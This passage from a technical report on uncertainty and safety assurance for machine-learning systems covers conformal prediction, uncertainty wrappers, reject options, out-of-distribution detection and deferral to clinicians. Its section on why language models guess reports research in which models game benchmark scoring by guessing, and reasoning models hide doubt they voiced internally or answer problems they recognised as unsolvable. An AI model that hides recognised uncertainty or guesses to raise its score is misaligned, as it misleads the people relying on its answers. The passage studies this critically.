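| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 47.5 points | 18.9 points |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 60.0 points | 15.5 points |

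Too little calibration data cannot explain these failures, because every task had more than 35,000 calibration cases. The prediction sets for the failing tasks became smaller, which reduced the safety margin when a larger one was needed. Standard tests detected distribution shift in all eight tasks, so they did not indicate which would fail. Heavy reliance on one input was a better warning sign. Predictions of shipping conditions and sales group, for instance, depended mainly on a document number that hardly ever recurred in later records. However, this sign also flagged one task whose coverage barely changed.

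The adaptive margins in the table come from a method that changes the working error target after each case. If $\alpha_t$ is the target at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 when the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, the next target is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss. The method recovered most of the lost coverage in Lee's experiment, but the sets for sales group grew to include between 74 and 89 percent of the 459 possible answers, which made them nearly useless. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A car can check its distance estimates by measuring again as it gets closer, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis.

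Lee also tried penalising sets that include many unlikely answers. This cut the loss of coverage from 73.5 to 10.4 points for sales group but increased it from 60.4 to 67.8 points for shipping conditions. The retraining gains are uncertain because they come from one training run per task, and none remained statistically significant after a correction for testing three tasks.

Fixes for distribution shift work better when developers know what kind of shift to expect. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes tests on changing mixtures of 26 known domains. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixtures, while three adaptive versions met it for all of them. Calibrating for the worst domain also met the target, but with far more coverage than necessary, a drawback similar to that of worst-case training.

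If developers have new inputs but not the correct answers for them, they can calibrate on the model's own guesses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, refined this approach and reduced the loss of coverage on three image data sets, but the prediction sets were larger. Their guarantee depends on the original classifier's accuracy and weakens as the inputs shift further.

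*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a general limit on how much coverage can change when prediction errors shift. Averaged over all error targets, the change is at most the peak density of the calibration errors multiplied by the average distance the errors have moved. For example, if the density peaks at 0.2 per metre and the errors move by half a metre on average, the average change is at most 10 percentage points. To use this limit in a safety case, developers need evidence of how far the errors could move.

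### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate piece of software that estimates how likely an existing model is to be wrong on the current input. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea using a model that recognises traffic signs. The wrapper bases its estimate on conditions people can understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the sign, and does not use the model's internal workings.

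As Gerber and colleagues explain, a decision tree first divides these conditions into groups with similar error rates. Developers then count the model's errors in each group on fresh, representative data, and the wrapper reports an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the calibration data contain 3,000 images of nearby signs in dry weather, with no errors, and 100 images of distant signs in rain, with 10 errors. At 95 percent confidence, the wrapper reports an error rate of at most 0.1 percent for the dry group and about 16 percent for the rainy group. The bound for the rainy group is well above the observed 10 percent because it is based on only 100 images. A separate check, such as one on the car's GPS position, estimates whether the model is outside its operational design domain.

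Because the tree has sharp boundaries, the estimate can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. A car that set its margin from this estimate might brake and release repeatedly. Gerber and colleagues smoothed the jumps in several ways. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but the results were harder to interpret and slower to compute. The bound is still an average within each group. If low sun blinds the camera and nobody included the sun's position among the conditions, the wrapper will underestimate the error rate on sunny evenings.

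*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) scores wrappers on how closely their uncertainty estimates match observed error rates and how well they separate easy cases from hard ones. Both measures are needed because a wrapper that reported the overall error rate for every image would match perfectly but be no help in telling the cases apart. The scoring also isolates overconfidence, the dangerous part of the mismatch, which comes from estimates that are too low.

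Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction and found that wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single predictions, which conformal prediction was not designed to give. Combining the two produced the prediction sets that adapted best to individual cases.

### A claim about stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how a wrapper can support an assurance case. Its example is a component that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. The claim is that, when there is a stop sign, the probability that the component misses it without giving a warning is below 0.002, with 99.99 percent confidence.

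Let $t$ be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, $s$ the probability that the car is outside the intended conditions, $d$ the share of misses that the wrapper flags, and $g$ the share of out-of-scope cases that other checks detect. Nobody can test the component on everything outside its scope, so the argument assumes that it always fails there. Apart from a negligible term, the claim then requires

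$$(1-s)(1-d)\,t + s(1-g) \leq 0.002.$$

The table adds one consideration at a time, with the figures that Kläs and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Consideration added | Highest permitted test bound |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| The car is out of scope in 0.05% of cases | 0.0015 |
| The wrapper flags at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| GPS reveals about half of the out-of-scope cases | 0.0025 |
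| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

With testing alone, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. The wrapper makes this requirement easier to meet. In the example, it flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42 percent, but the argument uses a figure of only 30 percent because 200 misses are a small sample.

Kläs and colleagues do not count any safety benefit from more advanced detectors of out-of-scope inputs, because developers cannot collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope and so cannot measure what share such a detector would catch. Developers should still install one as a last line of defence.

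A reviewer should also check the confidence level, because the test bound and the wrapper's detection rate each have a 0.01 percent chance of being wrong, and the confidence in both together may be only 99.98 percent. A more serious problem is that the inequality has no term for false alarms. A wrapper that attached a warning to every image would satisfy the claim but leave the car unable to drive.

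### The cost of a wide margin

A car that brakes needlessly delays its passengers and may be hit from behind. How much needless braking to accept depends on how bad it is compared with a collision. If a needless stop is a thousandth as bad, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision without braking exceeds 1 in 1,000. A 10 percent error target is unrelated to this threshold, and developers who choose it out of habit have not compared the harms.

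*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) measures how quickly wide margins become restrictive. Chang and Ahmed used 300 recorded driving sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. For each session, a planner chose a path for the next four seconds, and they compared the predicted clearance from other road users with the actual clearance. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a correction to subtract from future predictions. They certified a path if its predicted clearance minus the correction was at least zero.

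| Basis of the predicted clearance | Target coverage | Correction | Measured coverage | Paths certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| One predicted future | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Average of the worst 10% of predicted futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Average of the worst 10% of predicted futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

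With one predicted future, halving the error target more than doubled the correction. A car that braked whenever its path lacked a certificate would have braked in 31 percent of test sessions at the 90 percent target and 59 percent at the 95 percent target.

Predicting many futures and averaging the worst of them nearly removed the correction. The reserve was now in the prediction itself, which had become pessimistic. It was larger where other road users might do something dangerous and smaller elsewhere, so the planner kept far more of its paths. Certificates were wrong in three of the 150 test sessions, compared with one with a single predicted future, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

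The correction for a single future also varied by city, from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, where a few large errors among only 50 calibration sessions determined its size. A vehicle calibrated in Pittsburgh and deployed in Singapore could have far too little margin, while one calibrated in Singapore and deployed in Pittsburgh would brake unnecessarily.

Chang and Ahmed also let a simplified version intervene in 50 simulated drives. It replaced the planner's path in about 7 percent of planning steps, and the average driving score fell only from 0.944 to 0.940, mostly because the car made slower progress. However, collision rates did not change and the conformal guarantee does not cover this version, so the simulation is not evidence that the interventions make driving safer.

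A wide margin is least disruptive when the car responds to it gradually. At 12 m/s instead of 15 m/s, the car in the braking example needs only 15.6 metres to stop. If it had slowed to that speed when the uncertainty first grew, it could subtract the 10-metre margin from the estimated 30-metre distance to the obstacle and still stop with 4.4 metres to spare.

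## The reject option: when a model should decline to answer

A safety margin helps when a system can act on an imprecise answer, such as an estimate that an obstacle is 20 to 40 metres away. A model that has to report whether an X-ray shows a tumour can't do this, because the answer is either yes or no. If the evidence is too weak, a model with a reject option makes no prediction and the case goes elsewhere, usually to a person.

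### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when rejecting is the cheaper choice. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the standard form of the rule. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Rejecting is cheaper when

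$$1-p > d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-d.$$

With $d = 0.2$, the model should answer only if the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.8. If that probability is 0.75, answering has an expected loss of 0.25, so the model should reject the case. At 0.85 the expected loss falls to 0.15, and the model should answer. If there are just two classes and $d$ is above 0.5, rejecting is never worthwhile, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

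A missed illness usually costs more than a false alarm. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed illness, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $p$ the probability that the patient is ill. Reporting illness then has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and reporting health has an expected cost of $pM$. Comparing each with $d$ gives two thresholds:

$$\text{report health if } p < \frac{d}{M}, \qquad \text{report illness if } p > 1-\frac{d}{F}, \qquad \text{otherwise reject.}$$

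Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, notes that these thresholds make sense only if $d$ is below $MF/(M+F)$. Above that value, one of the two answers always has an expected loss no higher than that of rejecting.

If the loss is 10 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a rejection, the model should report health only when the probability of illness is below 2 percent, and should still report illness when it is above 80 percent. For a patient with a 10 percent chance of being ill, the rule with equal losses for both errors reports health. The new rule rejects the case because reporting health would have an expected loss of 1, five times the loss from a rejection.

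The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that they are hard to estimate with deep neural networks. However, applying the rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold a case is on. Their method for two classes uses two classifiers trained with different error costs. With $d = 0.2$, one reports illness only when the probability of illness is above 80 percent, and the other reports it when the probability is above 20 percent. If they disagree, the system rejects the case.

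### Coverage and the error that remains

For a model with a reject option, coverage is the share of cases it answers. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model answers case $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. The coverage $\phi$ and the selective risk, which is the average loss on answered cases, are

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Suppose a model would make 60 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, but it declines to answer on 200 of them, including 44 it would have gotten wrong. Its coverage is 80 percent, and its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 6 percent to 2 percent (16 of 800).

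Chow's rule requires a value for $d$, which developers often lack. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages, where it is hard to assign a meaningful cost to either a mistake or a rejection. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two methods that don't require $d$. Developers can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate.

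Geifman and El-Yaniv set the error rate in advance. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Better classifiers exist now, but the trade-off has the same form.

| Highest acceptable error | Measured error on answered images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 87% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |

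To get from 25 percent error to 2 percent, the classifier had to give up on about three quarters of the images.

The coverage a model can keep at a given error rate depends on how well its confidence score ranks the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest class probability with a score based on how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random neurons switched off each time. At 60 percent coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was about 10 percent with the highest class probability and more than 20 percent with the variation score. The score only has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so it doesn't need to be a true probability.

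### A threshold with a guarantee

An error rate measured on a sample could be low by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv choose the threshold using an upper bound on the true rate. Their procedure takes a trained model and $m$ fresh labelled cases, sorted by confidence. It tries a threshold in the middle of the list, counts the mistakes among the cases above it and calculates the bound. If the bound is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, which lets the model answer more cases. If not, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps.

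If $n$ cases are above the threshold and the model gets $e$ of them wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing at most $e$ mistakes if the true error rate is $b$. Developers choose $\delta$, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, and divide it by the number of steps $k$ because each step is another opportunity to be misled. With no mistakes and a single step, this is the calculation that gave the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure.

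Suppose the target is 2 percent, $\delta$ is 0.001 and there are 5,000 labelled cases, so the search takes 13 steps. At one threshold, the model answers 4,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. The observed error rate is 1 percent and the bound is about 1.7 percent, so the procedure can try a lower threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's published bounds look tighter than this formula allows. For a 1 percent target on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the model with their threshold answered on about 3,900 images and got about 31 wrong. The formula gives a bound of roughly 1.5 percent at their stated confidence, but they report 0.99 percent. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92 percent, which met the target, but a developer who uses the method in a safety case should still recalculate the bound.

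The guarantee has much the same limits as that of conformal prediction, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses for the same purpose. The labelled cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases in use. The guaranteed error rate is an average over all answered cases, so the rate for a particular group of patients may be higher. Coverage is not guaranteed, because a model with a poor confidence score may have to reject nearly every case to meet the target error rate.

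### Confidence where there are no data

Many classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept low confidence as a reason to reject where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary there lies where the classes really overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends only on the model's inductive bias, and they call distance from the boundary "fairly meaningless".

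For example, suppose a model learned from lung nodules between 5 and 30 millimetres wide, and it estimates the probability of cancer from the width $s$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4(s-15)}}.$$

A nodule of 15 millimetres has a probability of 50 percent, which is on the boundary. A nodule of 6 millimetres has a probability of about 3 percent. If a clerk types 60 instead of 6, the probability rises above 99.99 percent. The training data included no nodule of that size, yet Chow's rule would accept the answer at almost any value of $d$.

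A reject option therefore needs to check the input as well as the model's confidence in its answer. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call rejection of unfamiliar inputs novelty rejection and distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, which applies when the classes overlap or the model is too simple to separate them. More training data may not resolve ambiguity. If two diseases look identical on an X-ray, for example, training on more X-rays will not help the model distinguish them.

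An ambiguity check usually needs the model's output, but a novelty check can be a separate filter in front of the model. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that developers can add such a filter to any existing model and can easily see why a case was rejected. But the filter cannot learn from the model's mistakes. For rare combinations of features, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend the simpler rule of sending every such case for manual examination.

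### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and rejects those beyond a threshold. Some methods use the classifier's output, for example by treating a low maximum probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Others use the features, which are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's features $z$ are from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

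$$D(x) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within a class. With a single feature, $D$ is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average.

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts by mistake. They test "far" inputs, such as pictures of textures shown to an object classifier, separately from "near" ones that closely resemble the training categories. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested 18 detectors and their own addition, PLUS. For each class, PLUS uses a sparse autoencoder to find 16 characteristic directions among the features and measures how unusual an input is along them. The table gives some of their results for one image network trained on ImageNet, where lower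 numbers are better.

| Detector | What it uses | Near inputs accepted | Far inputs accepted | Near, with PLUS | Far, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest class probability | 82% | 52% | 69% | 44% |
| ViM | Features and outputs together | 74% | 29% | 68% | 26% |
| KNN | Distance to similar training examples | 71% | 32% | 67% | 28% |
| MDS++ | Distance to the nearest class average | 66% | 25% | 64% | 27% |

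PLUS improved the ranking of near inputs for all 18 detectors on all seven networks in the study, but the best detectors in the table still accepted nearly two thirds of near inputs.

The detector also raises many false alarms. Suppose a hospital uses MDS++ without the addition on 10,000 images, 100 of which are near inputs. The detector rejects about 34 of the 100, along with 495 familiar images. Staff would have to examine about 529 images to find 34 unfamiliar ones, and the classifier would still answer the other 66 near inputs.

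Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve this. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate a new class from the old ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.54, so it ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54 percent of the time.

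A classifier can also give a familiar picture a low class probability. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the classifier may split the probability among several labels. Ensembles and similar methods don't remove the problem, because they estimate uncertainty about the labels of known classes. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs still occur. This weakens the case for relying on an ensemble's disagreement to detect an unfamiliar input such as an overturned lorry.

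Developers could instead train the model with examples of an extra "anything else" class. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that standard tests can hide this weakness. Researchers often fit a detector on part of a collection of unfamiliar images and test it on the rest. Lee and Kang also tested fitted detectors on collections not used in the fitting.

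| Familiar images | AUC without fitting | AUC after fitting, same collection | AUC after fitting, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

These figures are for a linear rule fitted to the network's features. When tested on a new dataset, the rule lost most of its gain on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it became worse than a detector with no fitting. Choosing a single constant on a validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way. A developer who reports a detection rate in a safety case should therefore test on a source of unfamiliar inputs that was not used to develop the detector.

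Models trained on images and text together can compare a picture with the names of many things outside the training categories. They do very well on easy cases. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 0.01 percent of pictures of handwritten digits, but 60 percent of pictures from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different categories. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.86 on a hard set of near inputs, against 0.80 for an earlier method of the same type. This is progress, but the method still misranks about one in seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

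Rejecting every unfamiliar input would not be ideal either. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital may want its model to handle images from a different scanner. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outlier images lowered its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects. Novelty detection is most useful for inputs that have no correct answer among the model's classes. It detects these inputs reliably when they are very different from the training data but poorly when they are similar.

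### Groups that rejection leaves worse off

Rejection can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays from 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and rejects low-confidence cases.

| | Errors if it answers everyone | Errors among answered cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 66 of 900 (7%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 67% |
| Group B | 35 of 100 (35%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40% |
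| Everyone | 101 of 1,000 (10%) | 26 of 640 (4%) | 64% |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but a patient in group B who gets an answer is now more likely to get a wrong one. The model is often confidently wrong about this group, and it would have got many of the rejected cases right.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain how this can happen with pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. The prediction matters most for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated.

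Jones and colleagues tested rejection on five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to rely on such shortcuts. It raised average accuracy on all five. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model rejected more cases. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between groups widened. When the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst.

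These results are consistent with Chow's rule. If the probabilities were right within each group, the error rate among answered cases would be below $d$ in every group. Confident mistakes concentrated in one group show that the probabilities are wrong there, and a stricter threshold will not correct them. Jones and colleagues had more success with group DRO, the training method that minimises the loss of the worst group. It made accuracy similar across groups before any rejection, and rejecting cases then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

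Unequal coverage is itself a harm if rejected people wait longer or receive a worse service. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so these groups may face more rejections. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes not rejecting cases merely because a subgroup is small. Its method uses evidence from the broader group that contains the subgroup, and declines to predict only when the data rule out every possible answer. However, this could hide a real difference between the subgroup and the broader group. At a minimum, developers should report coverage and error for each group they can identify.

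### Why language models guess

A language model can decline by writing "I don't know", but its developers may have trained and tested it in ways that discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, a rejection is then penalized as heavily as an error, so $d = 1$ and the model should never reject. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by guessing and no chance by writing "I don't know".

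Imagine two models that each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. Model A admits that it does not know the other 30. Model B guesses and gets 6 of them right. Model B wins by 76 points to 70, although it also gave 24 false answers. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, proposes a negative score for errors. If a mistake costs $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average. Guessing then pays only when

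$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 4$, the threshold is 0.8, the same as in Chow's rule with $d = 0.2$. Model A still scores 70, but Model B now scores −20.

Changing the benchmarks would not remove every incentive for models to answer confidently when they are uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on ratings from people, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

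Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured how often models decline when they should. They assembled 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. The questions covered six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
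- Necessary information is missing from the context.
- The user's intention is unclear.

In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight, so a good response would ask for it. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to answer, asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty.

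The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never declined on MediQ, a medical set. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24 percent less often on average than the versions without it, and giving them more room to reason generally lowered the rate further. Sometimes the models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that a reasoning model had recognised a problem as unsolvable, even when it answered anyway.

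The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe may explain part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention got worse in the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Such a reward gives a model little reason to decline. Carefully written instructions improved abstention, but the researchers doubt that instructions can fix the underlying weakness.

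A language model judged whether each response counted as declining. Its judgments matched human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores don't show how well the more capable models of 2026 decline. Better performance on other tasks is not good evidence that newer models decline better, because accuracy and abstention did not consistently rise together in these tests. Developers who rely on a current model to decline should test it on unanswerable questions from the field where it will be used, with the same instructions it will be given there.

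### Where rejected cases go

An assurance case for the X-ray model could include the claim, held with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 2 percent of the answers it gives are wrong at the hospitals and with the scanners in its operational design domain. The evidence would be an error bound calculated from fresh, representative X-rays, with separate figures for each group of patients. Defeaters of this claim include distribution shift and any group of patients for which the model is confidently wrong. An out-of-distribution detector, such as the anomaly detector in the pedestrian braking system SMIRK, can support a further claim about specific kinds of unfamiliar input, but a high detection rate on textures would not support a claim about a rare lung disease.

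The case also needs a claim that every rejected input leads to a safe outcome in time. This affects Chow's rule because $d$ is the cost of whatever happens after a rejection. If a radiologist reviews the X-ray within an hour, $d$ may be small. If a car's vision system stops predicting at motorway speed and nothing takes over, a rejection may be as dangerous as an error, and a cautious threshold makes the car less safe. When there is no time for human review, the system needs something like a dead man's switch.

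Staff capacity matters as well as speed. If a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and the model answers 80 percent of them, staff must read the other 200. If a new scanner produces images unfamiliar to the model and coverage drops to 50 percent, staff must read 500. The error rate on answered cases might still meet its target while 300 more patients than planned wait for a result.

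## Passing uncertain cases to people

Passing a case to a person makes a system safer only if the person is likely to do better than the model and has time to look at it. A blurred X-ray may be just as hard for a radiologist to read as for a classifier. Developers who rely on staff to review uncertain cases therefore need to know how accurate the staff are on those cases and how many they can handle at once.

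### Comparing the model with the person

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same fixed cost. Learning to defer replaces it with an estimate of how likely the person is to be wrong on each case. Let $e_M(x)$ be the model's expected loss on case $x$, $e_H(x)$ the person's expected loss, and $c$ the cost of asking. The system should send the case to the person when

$$e_M(x) > e_H(x) + c.$$

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that removing the person's loss from the training objective turns the problem back into ordinary rejection. If the person is equally accurate on every case, the two approaches agree, and Chow's $d$ is $e_H + c$.

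A rule based on the model's confidence alone ignores that people and models can find different cases hard. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking a radiologist as a loss of 0.02. The rule sends the radiologist every X-ray for which the model's chance of error is above 15 percent.

| X-ray | Model's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Who decides under the confidence rule | Who decides under the deferral rule |
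|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30% | 35% | Radiologist | Model |
| Hairline fracture | 10% | 3% | Model | Radiologist |
| Clear | 1% | 1% | Model | Model |

The expected cost of the three cases is 0.41 if the model decides them all, 0.48 under the confidence rule and 0.36 under the deferral rule. The confidence rule does worse than letting the model decide every case because it sends the radiologist the one image that the model reads better than the radiologist does. No other confidence threshold would bring the expected cost below 0.41 here.

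To estimate $e_H$, developers need records of people's decisions on past cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use such records to train a classifier together with a "rejector" that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. The classifier can then specialize in cases where the expert is weak, which helps most when data are scarce. A drawback for safety is that the classifier may do badly on cases meant for the expert if the expert is unavailable.

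*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends the method to several experts, each with their own cost. A trainee with a 6 percent chance of missing the hairline fracture and a cost of 0.01 has a total expected cost of 0.07. The radiologist's total is 0.05, so the system should choose the radiologist.

### From old records to screening trials

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that decides when an existing medical classifier should defer to a clinician. To learn at which scores the classifier is more accurate than the clinician, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a few hundred past patients. It typically accepts the classifier's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between.

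On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual workflow without missing more cancers. In simulations, clinicians also had two thirds fewer cases to read. These results came entirely from historical records, so they depend on the assumption that a clinician who receives a deferred case will give the same opinion as one who never worked with the system.

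Later trials tested related arrangements on women attending screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The medical news site ecancer reports that the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists with AI support had 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers than those doing standard reading, with no increase in false positives. The trial's final results concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. The rate with AI was no worse than with standard reading, within the margin set for the trial.

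A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that software can safely clear women on its own. The AITIC study, with 31,301 women, tested a workflow in which software alone cleared low-risk mammograms. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women (Institut national du cancer, 2026). But the share of women recalled for further tests rose by 14.8 percent, more than the study's margin allowed. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8 percent without the new workflow and 5.5 percent with it. For every 1,000 women, the new workflow therefore found one more cancer and recalled about six more women who did not have cancer.

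When software reads chest X-rays, the workload left for radiologists can vary widely. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software handled an average of 42.3 percent of X-rays without a radiologist, but the share ranged from 15 to 99.8 percent across studies. Much of the difference depended on whether the patients came from the general population or a group with more disease. The software's average sensitivity was 97.8 percent, so it missed about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. That sensitivity is higher than the radiologists', which ranged from 53.6 to 95.5 percent, but no radiologist would review the abnormal X-rays that the software had cleared.

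A deferral threshold can also become wrong when a system moves from old records to a working clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without the software influencing care at those sites. The test on new cases revealed a distribution shift, and the thresholds needed recalibration.

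In uncertain cases, combining a person's decision with the model's is sometimes better than relying on the person alone. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a retrospective study of 130,838 mammograms, combined the radiologist's decision with the software's in such cases. The AUC was 0.884, compared with 0.830 for unaided radiologists.

### What people do when the machine defers

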